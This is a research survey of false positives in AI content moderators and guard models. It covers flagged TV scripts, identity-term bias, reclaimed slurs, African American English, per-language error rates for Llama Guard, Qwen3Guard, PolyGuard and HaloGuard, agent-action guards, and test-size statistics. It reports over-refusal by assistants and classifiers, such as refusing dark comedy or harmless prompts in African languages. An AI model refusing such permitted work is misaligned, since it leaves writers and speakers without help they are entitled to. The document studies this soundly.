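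HateCheck tested four detectors in 2021. They correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs (slurs that the targeted group has adopted for its own use), but almost all harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea". Sabadin and colleagues think this is because the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few slurs used in solidarity.

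Fiction writers, dialect speakers and people writing about identity mostly encounter moderation services such as OpenAI's and guard models such as Llama Guard, rather than the weapons and hacking classifiers that block biologists and security staff.

### Television scripts and film plots

For *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (2024), Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues tested in late 2023 whether OpenAI's moderation would accept popular American television. They collected 3,309 synopses of 1,392 first-season episodes from 100 shows and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from them. They ran these scripts and 81 real ones through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that scores text in eleven categories, such as violence, hate and self-harm.

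| Scripts | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Real scripts, all | 69.1% |
| Real scripts rated TV-PG (unsuitable for younger children) | 50% |
| Real scripts rated TV-14 (unsuitable for under-14s) | 71% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 18.6% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 17.2% |

Violence was by far the most common reason for a flag. Among the GPT-3.5 scripts, the endpoint was significantly more likely to flag drama, animation, science fiction, horror, crime, fantasy and thrillers. It often passed a synopsis and then flagged the script that GPT wrote from it, so a writer could get a flag even when nothing in their request had triggered one.

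The gap between real and generated scripts doesn't show that GPT wrote milder scripts. Real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while generated ones averaged about 576 in a pilot test, so a real script had about twenty times as much text that could trigger a flag. Some of the GPT-4 outputs counted as scripts were also refusals, which contained nothing for the endpoint to flag.

ChatGPT at the time either left flagged text readable with an orange warning or hid it behind a red notice, and the endpoint's flags don't distinguish the two. Some flags were also correct. A classifier is right to label a gunfight as violent, and the label causes a problem only if a company treats violence in a story as grounds for blocking it.

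Several of the same researchers then tested more systems on plot summaries. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) counted a flag on a film or television plot as a false positive if the film or episode was rated suitable for teenagers. On a collection made up mostly of such plots, the false-positive rate was about 3% for OpenAI's endpoint, 6% for Llama Guard and 8% for Claude. The Claude system was a general model, Claude 3 Haiku, with a short moderation prompt, not a constitutional classifier. Llama Guard was version 2, so these rates are also out of date.

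Those rates are much lower than the 69% for real scripts, but summaries are a much easier test because a summary might say only that a detective finds a body, whereas the script shows the killing. Someone who pastes in a whole chapter of a thriller probably faces a rate closer to the one for scripts.

The reasons for the false positives also differed between systems. Proebsting and colleagues read 50 of each system's false positives on this collection. Violence appeared in 29 of the OpenAI endpoint's and 32 of Claude's, but in only 11 of Llama Guard's. In 34 of Llama Guard's 50, the team found no violence, sex, hate, politics, religion or bias, so writers often could not have avoided the flag by toning down violence. The prompt the team used with Llama Guard allows discussion of violence and sexuality but does not mention fiction.

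For other kinds of creative writing, the evidence is mostly complaints. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) collected comedians' opinions of AI writing tools. One comedian who writes dark material said the assistant wouldn't produce any because it seemed to treat the user as suicidal. Another argued that writers moderate themselves and can leave out anything they don't like. The comedians blamed "moderation" in general, which could mean a classifier or the assistant's own over-refusal. Nobody measured how often material was blocked or refused.

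Assistants themselves may be getting less restrictive. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) examines how they handle books that people have formally challenged in American libraries, and describes a shift from refusals to warnings at both Western and Chinese companies. This shift helps writers only if a separate classifier doesn't block the answer.

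### Text that names a group

Proebsting and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether text about some groups is wrongly flagged more often than other text. They tagged about 568,000 texts with nine identities, using human labels, lists of terms, and film and television categories. About 96% of the texts were comments, tweets and other short items that earlier researchers had labelled as acceptable or not.

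The team then used regression to estimate how much each tag changed the odds of a false positive, holding constant the other tags, the text's length and whether it came from the newer, mostly fictional collection. Converted to odds ratios, the results are:

| Text about | Llama Guard 2 | OpenAI's endpoint | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Christian religions | 5.4 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| White people | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
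| Non-white people | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Women | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| LGBT people | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Men | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Straight people | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Disabled people | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Christians | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

An odds ratio of 1 means the tag made no difference. If Llama Guard wrongly flagged 10% of otherwise similar texts, an odds ratio of 5.4 would mean it wrongly flagged about 38% of texts about Islam, Judaism or another non-Christian religion.

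Text about a dominant group can be wrongly flagged more often than text about marginalised groups. On the comments and tweets, Llama Guard's false-positive rate was about 20% overall but nearly 50% for text about white people, its highest rate for any group. Naming any race seems to raise the score, probably because people who write "white people" in an online comment are often arguing about race.

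The reasons for flags often matched stereotypes. The systems were more likely to flag text about disability for self-harm, text about LGBT people for sexual content, and text about non-Christian religions for hate. Text about straight people also got more flags for sexual content, so the topic of sexual orientation may itself be partly what triggers them.

One of the published figures for Claude must be wrong. The paper reports an overall false-positive rate of 0.6 on the comments and tweets, and a rate 1.97 times as high for text about white people, which would be 118%. An earlier version, by Anigboro, Crawford and colleagues (2024), reports an overall rate of 0.30, which would make the rate for text about white people a plausible 59%.

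Some of the other false positives are debatable. The team read 50 of Llama Guard's false positives on the comments and tweets and judged that 18 contained biased speech against a named group, although the text had originally been labelled acceptable. For OpenAI's endpoint, the number was 23. A stricter labeller would have counted some of those flags as correct, which might shrink the gaps between groups.

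To separate the effect of a group's name from that of the surrounding text, the team also used short phrases that differ only in the identity term. OpenAI had trained its endpoint on similar phrases, and the endpoint gave almost no false positives for seven of the nine groups. For LGBT terms, its false-positive rate was still 3.6 times its overall rate on these phrases, though this amounted to only 79 wrong flags in a set with 15,140 phrases about LGBT people. Training on such phrases evidently works for many identity terms, but the endpoint still had trouble with identities in longer, real texts.

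The film results show that a group label can be misleading. Claude wrongly flagged about 25% of the acceptable texts about men in the mostly fictional collection, three times its overall rate. But many of the "men" films came from Wikipedia categories such as films about kings, princes and brothers. Films about kings tend to include wars, so Claude was probably reacting to the violence.

A larger audit, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), supports the general pattern. It covered five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services flagged too much counter-speech (replies that condemn hate) and too much content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. They also missed hate expressed in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, so a group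 can have its harmless posts blocked while attacks on it get through.

### Reclaimed slurs

More recent guard models still have trouble with reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested several on 300 English posts, each containing a slur against Black people, gay men or women. Members of the targeted communities had judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly all of the derogatory ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer posts, but it still flagged reclaimed uses of the slurs against Black people and gay men at high rates, and it labeled both reclaimed and derogatory posts as hate.

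Those flags look like mistakes under Llama Guard 3's own rules. Its hate category covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people" for personal characteristics, which a term of affection between friends doesn't do. But the Llama Guard version that Proebsting and colleagues audited had a rule that text "should not use slurs", which arguably required it to flag a reclaimed slur or a slur spoken by a villain in a novel.

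However, WildGuard's 100% is not its rate for ordinary posts. Its developers designed it for requests to an AI assistant, not for social media. The posts came from a collection of texts chosen because another toxicity model had rated them either very toxic or not toxic at all. The people who labelled the posts were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but WildGuard and Llama Guard were given no such instruction.

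That missing information matters because the same words can be friendly from one speaker and abusive from another. But even knowing the author's identity might not settle whether a post is abusive. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), who created the collection, had 21 people from the affected communities label the posts. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay men and 0.06 for the one against Black people. A guard model's false-positive rate on such posts therefore depends heavily on whose judgement counts as correct.

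Changing the written policy helps some systems, but it does not necessarily make them better at telling reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. Its F1 score for identifying reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system they tested. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the slur against Black people, the drops were 0.15 and 0.13, so for that slur the new sentence had much the same effect as raising the threshold for flagging a post. They could not test the change on Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard, whose outputs did not vary with the prompt.

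A style of speech can cause false alarms, just as a single word can. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, which ran tweets by well-known American drag queens through a widely used toxicity-scoring service. The service rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults to bond and to prepare one another for real hostility, while a white nationalist can express contempt in polite language.

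### African American English

Two 2019 studies, both summarised by Sabadin and colleagues, found that classifiers flag African American English more often than other English. Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Thomas Davidson, Debasmita Bhattacharya and Ingmar Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and every classifier labelled tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

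Some of the extra flags could have been correct, but another experiment by Sap and colleagues suggests that many were false positives. When labellers were told which dialect a tweet was probably in, they were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The original labels therefore partly reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect, and classifiers trained on them learned the same error.

Sabadin and colleagues point out that African American English is a variety of the language with the most training data, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. But a classifier can be trained on a great deal of English that includes very little of this dialect. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because the filters developers use to clean the data remove it disproportionately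 often.

Newer language models still react to dialect. *Who Speaks Matters* (2025) tested whether models changed their verdicts on whether a text was hateful when the text was edited to state the speaker's linguistic identity or to include features of the speaker's dialect. The dialect features changed the verdicts more often than the explicit statements did. Larger models were more robust, but many safety classifiers are small. Verdicts could change in either direction, so the results don't give a false-positive rate.

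There is also evidence of bias in reward models, which score possible answers during training so that the assistant learns to give the kind people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that these models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on text in African American English, and often scored it below equivalent text in mainstream white English. Although a reward model doesn't block anything, it can steer an assistant away from the dialect even when the user writes in it.

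None of these studies gives a false-positive rate for a current guard model on African American English, and there does not seem to be a published one. It would be fairly easy to measure with Mire and colleagues' method, which used pairs of texts with the same content in each variety of English. A tester could run harmless pairs through Llama Guard and count how often it flagged only the African American English version.

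## Error rates by language in Llama Guard and other guard models

Guard models usually miss more harmful content in other languages than in English. They also raise more false alarms in some cases, depending on the model and the language, but little evidence has been published on this. Many developers report only an F1 score for each language, which combines both kinds of error into one number, and some don't break down their results by language.

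### Meta's figures for Llama Guard

The best published table is in *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3. It gives false-positive rates for Llama Guard 3 and the previous version in the seven languages Llama Guard 3 supports besides English. Meta measured these rates on its internal test set, with prompts and answers combined.

| Language | False-positive rate, Llama Guard 2 | False-positive rate, Llama Guard 3 | F1, Llama Guard 3 |
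|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.2% | 3.6% | 94.3 |
| German | 6.2% | 3.2% | 87.7 |
| Hindi | 6.2% | 5.0% | 87.1 |
| Italian | 3.9% | 3.8% | 87.3 |
| Portuguese | 3.2% | 6.0% | 86.0 |
| Spanish | 0.1% | 2.3% | 87.5 |
| Thai | 7.8% | 3.0% | 83.4 |

Thai has the lowest F1 score but a below-average false-positive rate, so its weakness is probably missed harm.

The average false-positive rate across the seven languages barely changed between versions, from 4.1% to 3.8%. But the rate halved for German, fell by more than half for Thai, tripled for French, and nearly doubled for Portuguese. A company running a Portuguese chatbot could have seen about twice as many false alarms after upgrading, even though Meta described the new version as having "much lower false positive rates".

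Llama Guard 4 supports the same eight languages. Neither version officially covers Chinese, Arabic, Russian, Japanese, Indonesian or Bengali, although developers can still use either one on text in those languages. Meta's newer model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, no longer reports results for each language and gives only an average for the seven non-English languages. The next table compares English with the other languages on both cards.

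| | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, prompts in English | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts in other languages | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, answers in English | 4.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, answers in other languages | 3.3% | 19.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, answers in English | 11% | 31% |
| Llama Guard 4, answers in other languages | 3% | 57% |

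In every pair, the guard flagged less harmless text outside English and missed more harmful text.

Llama Guard 4 looks much worse than Llama Guard 3 here only because Meta used a different test. In the Llama Guard 4 model card, Meta also compares the two models on the same items. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 14% of harmless English answers in that comparison, up from 4% on the older test. False-positive rates for different languages can therefore be compared only if they come from the same test.

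On the newer test, English speakers got nearly four times as many false alarms as speakers of the other languages. In the bell-curve model from the worked example, Llama Guard 4's error rates imply that harmless and harmful scores are about 1.7 standard deviations apart, both in English and in the other languages. So the model may distinguish harmful from harmless text about equally well in all these languages but give lower scores outside English. If so, a lower threshold for the other languages would catch more harm but raise false alarms to about the English level. This is only a rough inference, because Meta weighted the harm categories equally for English but averaged over languages for the rest. The explanation also doesn't fit Llama Guard 3, whose misses on answers nearly tripled outside English while its false alarms hardly fell.

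### PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard

Two newer guard models cover many more languages, but their developers mostly report F1 scores. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard model for 17 languages: the eight that Llama Guard supports, plus Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian and Swedish. On the paper's own test, the average F1 scores for harmful requests across all 17 languages are 87.1 for the larger version of PolyGuard and 68.0 for Llama Guard 3.

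The non-English part of that test is GPT-4o's translation of the English test set WildGuardMix, with each translation keeping the label of its original. About three-quarters of PolyGuard's training examples are also machine translations. Online workers proficient in each language checked 50 items per language, spread over training and test data, prompts and answers, and harmful and harmless items. That leaves about six harmless test prompts per language, far too few to reveal a problem in any one language.

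In the check, the reviewers' majority verdict on a translated item almost always matched their verdict on the English original. But they often disagreed with one another about which items were harmful, with an agreement of 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Sabadin and colleagues also object to tests that use translated text, because it is not how people actually speak. A guard could do well on translated English and still misclassify real requests because of their slang, spelling and local references.

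Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model from the Chinese company Alibaba that supports 119 languages and dialects. But Chinese and English make up nearly half of its training data, eleven other languages make up most of the rest, and all remaining languages together make up less than 6%. The team used machine translation to extend the data to 15 additional languages, so for roughly a hundred of the 119, the model probably depends on the existing abilities of its underlying language model.

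The published scores cover about 40 languages, but only ten have individual scores. The table shows F1 scores on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts for testing toxicity detection. Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. Its strict setting treats controversial texts as unsafe, and its loose setting treats them as safe.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 |
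|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1 | 74.8 | 50.0 | 37.6 |
| Chinese | 90.6 | 62.4 | 47.4 | 35.1 |
| Arabic | 88.4 | 43.5 | 46.6 | 44.4 |
| Spanish | 88.9 | 77.4 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| French | 90.8 | 68.9 | 49.4 | 36.2 |
| Indonesian | 75.3 | 54.9 | 50.7 | 40.7 |
| Italian | 88.0 | 74.7 | 46.2 | 32.7 |
| Japanese | 91.3 | 53.9 | 49.2 | 50.2 |
| Korean | 86.2 | 54.9 | 46.6 | 42.1 |
| Russian | 91.9 | 68.0 | 48.9 | 37.7 |
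| 30 others (average) | 83.9 | 43.9 | 46.0 | 42.7 |

Qwen3Guard scores 8 points lower on the 30 less prominent languages than on English under the strict setting, and 31 points lower under the loose setting. Loosening the setting can only remove flags, so the lower scores must come from toxic prompts that the model no longer catches. A developer who picks the loose setting to reduce false alarms therefore gives up much more protection in Arabic or Japanese than in Spanish.

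F1 reveals little about false alarms, as Llama Guard 4's scores show. The model scores 50.2 in Japanese, which it doesn't support, and 29.5 in Spanish, which it does. It may be better at spotting toxic Japanese, or it may flag more of everything in Japanese, which can raise F1 on a test with many toxic prompts even though ordinary users get more false alarms.

The other tests in the report rely on machine translation. The Qwen Team translated four English test sets into Chinese with its own translation model and tested answers in 17 languages on PolyGuard's translated set. On PolyGuard's set, the strict 8B model scored 78.4 in English and averaged 77.0 in the eight languages without individual scores, a gap of only 1.4 points.

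### Commercial classifiers

No false-positive rate by language appears to be public for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, OpenAI's cyber safeguards or OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

OpenAI has published academic exam scores by language for gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that others can download and run. The scores are fairly even, at 82.1 in Arabic, 80.2 in Bengali and 83.5 in German for the larger version at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* warns that they "do not directly assess performance during content classification", so a model could do well on the exam in Bengali and still misjudge which Bengali requests are dangerous.

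Outsiders can test the moderation endpoint. Kumar and colleagues measured its F1 on RTP-LX as 87.5 in English and 74.1 in other languages. The F1 of Google's moderation service fell less, from 90.4 to 83.2. These scores don't show whether the extra errors were false alarms or misses.

Anthropic's classifiers are harder to test from outside, and there is little evidence about them beyond anecdotes, such as the April complaint about flagged Russian prompts in Claude Code. Russian text may raise the classifier's score, or the content of those prompts may have triggered the flags. Nobody seems to have run the simple experiment of comparing the same harmless coding requests in Russian and English.

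### Independent tests with harmless requests

#### Guards for AI agents

The most careful independent measurement covers guards for AI agents, which check each action an agent is about to take, such as sending an email or making a payment. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) took 1,220 agent actions, 868 of them harmless, and translated the user's original request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. They left everything else unchanged, so any change in a guard's verdict had to come from the language of the request or from random variation. To measure the random variation, they also ran the guards on requests that differed only in spacing.

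The table shows how the false-positive rate changed, in percentage points, for eight of the guards tested.

| Guard | Rate in English | German | French | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | +4.7 | +0.1 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +5.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30.3% | +0.3 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.8 | +2.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 26.2% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +2.5 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2% | −0.7 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
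| TS-Guard | 7.1% | +3.6 | +1.0 | +2.8 | −2.2 | +1.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 43.8% | −7.6 | −5.4 | −3.8 | −5.3 | −3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.2% | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Across five small general-purpose models, the false-positive rate rose by an average of 0.9 points in Swahili and Amharic (95% interval 0.3 to 1.4). The rise was about 1.2 points in Amharic and 0.6 in Swahili. The share of attacks the models caught also fell by an average of about 0.9 points in the two languages.

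Some guards changed much more than that average. The share of harmless actions that Nemotron 3.5 blocked was 4.1 percentage points higher when the request was in Turkish. For TS-Guard, a model built for this job, the share rose from 7.1% to about 9.9%, a relative increase of 40%. But ShieldAgent, another purpose-built guard, blocked fewer harmless actions in every other language than in English. Languages with less text also didn't always have larger increases. Nemotron 3.5 did almost as badly in German as in Amharic, which has far less text.

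The strongest models hardly changed, but this doesn't prove that they judge Amharic requests well. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts on the original English benchmark when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the user's request, so it evidently decided from the agent's actions and the surrounding text. The design may also understate the problem for ordinary chat, where the whole conversation might be in Swahili and a guard would have no English text to use.

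#### Harmless prompts in African languages

For assistants, as opposed to classifiers, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, offer a direct comparison. They took 100 harmless English prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a guide to getting an edge in online exams. Native speakers corrected machine translations of these into African languages. The team gave them to eight assistants and sorted the replies into answers, refusals and "deflections", which are off-target or incoherent replies that suggest the assistant didn't understand. Averaging their results over the eight assistants gives:

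| Language | Answered | Refused | Off target |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 48% | 13% |
| Swahili | 38% | 45% | 18% |
| Igbo | 34% | 41% | 24% |
| Hausa | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Amharic | 32% | 38% | 31% |
| Chichewa | 31% | 37% | 32% |
| Yoruba | 29% | 33% | 38% |

Akinode and colleagues found no clear difference between English and the African languages in how often assistants refused, though the averages suggest slightly fewer refusals outside English. Off-target replies, however, were three times as common in Yoruba as in English. A Yoruba speaker was therefore less likely to get a useful answer even though the assistants refused less, so counting only refusals would have made Yoruba speakers seem better off.

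The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-4.1 sorted the replies. On a sample of replies to harmful prompts, its labels matched those of native speakers 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. The refusal rates are also high partly because the prompts were chosen to look alarming, so they are a poor guide to how assistants handle everyday requests. The study tested assistants, and a separate classifier might show a different pattern because it can't give an off-target reply. When it doesn't understand a text, it must still give a score that determines whether the text passes.

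#### Southeast Asian languages

Sabadin and colleagues cite SEAHateCheck, a 2026 hate-speech test for Southeast Asian languages, in which accuracy was lowest in Tagalog. Accuracy counts false alarms and missed hate speech together, so this result doesn't establish that Tagalog speakers get more false alarms.

### How large a gap has to be

Some language always comes last in a table like these, even if a guard treats every language alike. Suppose that a guard wrongly flags exactly 10% of harmless text in each of ten languages, and that a tester tries 100 harmless items per language. The measured rates will scatter around 10% with a standard deviation of

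√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

With ten such measurements, the highest and the lowest are on average about 3.1 standard deviations apart. The tester should therefore expect a gap of 9.2 points between the best and worst language from chance alone, as Sabadin and colleagues confirmed by simulation. Their results for other sizes, again with a true rate of 10% everywhere, are:

| Items per language | Expected gap, 5 languages | Expected gap, 10 languages | Expected gap, 20 languages |
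|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 points | 9.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 6.5 points | 7.9 points |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 4.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 800 | 2.5 points | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

Testing more languages widens the gap that chance alone produces between the highest and lowest error rates, so a developer who tests more languages will tend to look less fair. Halving that gap requires four times as many test items.

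A tester also needs enough items to detect a real difference between languages. If one language has an error rate of 20% and the others 10%, about 200 items per language give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 per language. Only harmless items count towards these totals when measuring false positives. To compare miss rates as well, a tester needs an equal number of harmful items.

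The usual confidence interval doesn't work well for the gap between the best and worst languages, because that gap can never be negative. In simulations with no true gap, the standard resampling method never produced an interval that included zero. Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the results among the languages many times and checking how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the observed one.

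#### Llama Guard

Llama Guard 3's false-positive rates run from 2.3% in Spanish to 6.0% in Portuguese, a gap of 3.7 points. Meta doesn't give the size of its test sets. With 200 harmless items per language, chance alone would produce a gap about that large, so the table wouldn't be evidence of a real difference between languages.

The model card gives Llama Guard 2 a false-positive rate of 0.1% in Spanish. If this is a simple percentage, the Spanish test set must have contained at least 667 harmless items, because one false alarm in a smaller set would have rounded to 0.2% or more. If the other test sets were as large, chance could explain a gap of up to about 2 points, so the larger gap between Portuguese and Spanish is probably real. The order of Thai, German, French and Italian could still be due to chance, because their rates all lie between 3.0% and 3.8%.

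The difference between 11% and 3% for Llama Guard 4 is easier to trust. Even with only 200 harmless answers in each group, a gap that wide would be unlikely to arise by chance, though differences in how the categories are weighted could explain some of it.

#### The independent tests

TukaBench has only 100 harmless prompts per language, so at a refusal rate of 40%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 12 points between an assistant's highest and lowest refusal rates across the six African languages. This is an upper limit because the prompts are translations of the same 100 originals, which removes some of the variation. The differences between Grok 4.3's refusal rates, which range from 39% to 49%, could easily be noise. Claude Haiku 4.5's probably aren't, since it refused 41% of the harmless prompts in Amharic and 15% in Yoruba.

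The agent study can detect smaller changes because it compares each guard's verdicts on the same actions. But its 1,220 actions come from only 58 user requests, and a few of these account for much of the change. When the team translated one request for a Paris hotel into Turkish, the share of its 26 actions that TS-Guard blocked rose from 12% to 92%. If all 26 were harmless, that request would account for about 2.4 points of the 2.8-point rise in TS-Guard's false-positive rate in Turkish. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow for this reason. A different set of 58 requests might give quite different results for Turkish.

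Better measurements wouldn't require much new material. PolyGuard's test set has about 1,700 items per language, enough to detect fairly small gaps if anyone reported false positives separately. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces 8,400 prompts that look harmful but are meant to be harmless, with 1,200 each in English, Chinese, French, Italian, German, Spanish and Japanese. The set was designed for assistants, but a tester could run it through a guard model. It wouldn't help speakers of the languages with the least data, because it doesn't include those languages.

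### More false alarms or more missed harm?

The evidence that guard models miss more harmful text in languages other than English is much stronger. Llama Guard's own figures show this for both prompts and answers, and independent tests suggest the same. Kumar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on sets of toxic text and found that it caught 40% of the English examples, 12% of the Thai tweets and 10% of the Ukrainian examples. Thai is one of its supported languages. Differences between the texts may explain part of the gap. On the same collection, OpenAI's moderation endpoint caught nearly all the toxic Portuguese text but only 54% of the English, and it's unlikely that it handles Portuguese better than English.

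False alarm rates rose slightly in Swahili and Amharic for small agent guards, and more in Turkish for certain guards, but they were lower outside English for Llama Guard 4 and ShieldAgent. In Sabadin and colleagues' hate-speech experiment, PolyGuard and the larger Qwen3Guard missed far more hate speech in Arabic and romanised Hindi than in English, while their false alarm rates varied much less. Speakers of poorly covered languages can therefore expect less protection from most guard models, and some models will also give them more false alarms.

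A guard model can have a low false-positive rate in a language because it works poorly in that language and flags almost nothing, harmful or harmless. That may suit someone who only wants help with homework, but not someone who relies on the guard to filter out abuse. The missed harmful text also gives the developer a reason to lower the threshold for that language, which will raise the number of false alarms unless the guard also gets better at telling harmful text from harmless.

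## Why a classifier's errors change with the language

Developers of multilingual safety classifiers often collect or generate examples in English and machine-translate them. Depending on which examples they translate, the classifier can learn to treat a whole writing system as dangerous. This happened to an early version of HaloGuard, an open guard model from Astroware AI. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful.

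### Unbalanced training data

HaloGuard copies the training method of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. In early tests, its miss rate was well above its English rate when prompts were translated. One early design added translations of the harmful English examples but not of the harmless ones. All the Chinese text in the training data was therefore harmful, so the classifier could label it correctly from the script alone.

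To correct this, the developers translated harmless examples too. They had generated a harmless request for each type of harmful one, on the same topic and with similar vocabulary. For example, they paired a request about committing arson with one about how investigators detect accelerants. They translated both the harmful and harmless requests into 46 languages so that the classifier could not infer the label from the language or script. But too many harmless translations can make the classifier miss harmful prompts. In one build, they grew to about 66% of the examples, and the classifier caught fewer harmful prompts in English.

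The developers call the fix "only partial". The table gives results from their own multilingual test for the two released models, which have 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Prompts | Harmless flagged, 0.8B | Harmless flagged, 4B | Harmful missed, 0.8B | Harmful missed, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| "European / Semitic" | 16.2% | 12.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
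| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 17.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| "Indic" | 68.5% | 60.7% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| "Southeast Asian" | 62.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 12.0% |

Prompts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic script now get about as many false alarms as English ones, so a non-Latin script alone no longer seems to trigger a flag. But the smaller model still flags about two-thirds of the harmless prompts in the last two groups. The developers didn't report a false-positive rate for the early version, so outsiders can't tell how much the balancing helped.

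The "Indic" and "Southeast Asian" groups may each contain only one language. Each model has the same overall F1 score on this test as on PolyGuard's test set (86.1 for one model and 88.0 for the other), although the developers describe the test as internal and separate from PolyGuard's. Weighting each group by its number of languages in PolyGuard's set also exactly reproduces the published averages of 23.9% and 19.2% of harmless prompts flagged. If the table shows results on that set, "Indic" means only Hindi and "Southeast Asian" only Thai, but the developers don't say so.

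The developers partly blame a shortage of harmful training examples, which they say is most severe in the Indic and Southeast Asian languages, but their own figures contradict this. Harmful examples make up 29% of the Indic training data and 30% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where false alarms are no more common than in English. Something else must be responsible, perhaps the quality of the translations or the underlying model's knowledge of these languages.

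Other guards may have learned a weaker version of the same shortcut. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated only the user's request to an AI agent, the guards that became stricter mostly changed their verdicts in cases where nothing else in the record repeated the request. Rewording the request in English had much less effect. The researchers suggest that these guards are more likely to flag a request simply because it is in a foreign language. This explanation is tentative because they proposed it after seeing the results.

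### Machine-translated examples

Balancing the examples helps only if the translations are good. HaloGuard's developers found that one "translation" was a refusal in Swahili, which a filter designed for English had let through with a harmless label. Repetitive loops spoiled over a quarter of one provider's Yoruba output. Translation models also tend to turn slang and fragments into complete, formal sentences, unlike what many people type.

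Translated prompts were hardest to check in the languages where translation quality was lowest. The developers used a second model to confirm that the translations kept their harmful intent, but it rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that other checks and a manual review had found accurate. They turned this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

Even an accurate translation keeps the English-centred people, places and institutions of the original, as *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) points out.

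Still, poor translation is probably not the main reason for the gaps that researchers measure. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of AI assistants in ten languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a given prompt was in a given language, although a few severe mistranslations gave extreme results. But these were test prompts for assistants, so translated training examples could still harm a classifier. None of these studies tested that by training the same classifier once on translated examples and once on native-written ones.

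### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues measured both kinds of error in English and ten other languages. They tested five freely available systems:

- a keyword list that flags any text containing one of its offensive words
- a toxicity classifier that flags any text it scores at 0.5 or more
- two sizes of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters
- PolyGuard, with 7 billion parameters

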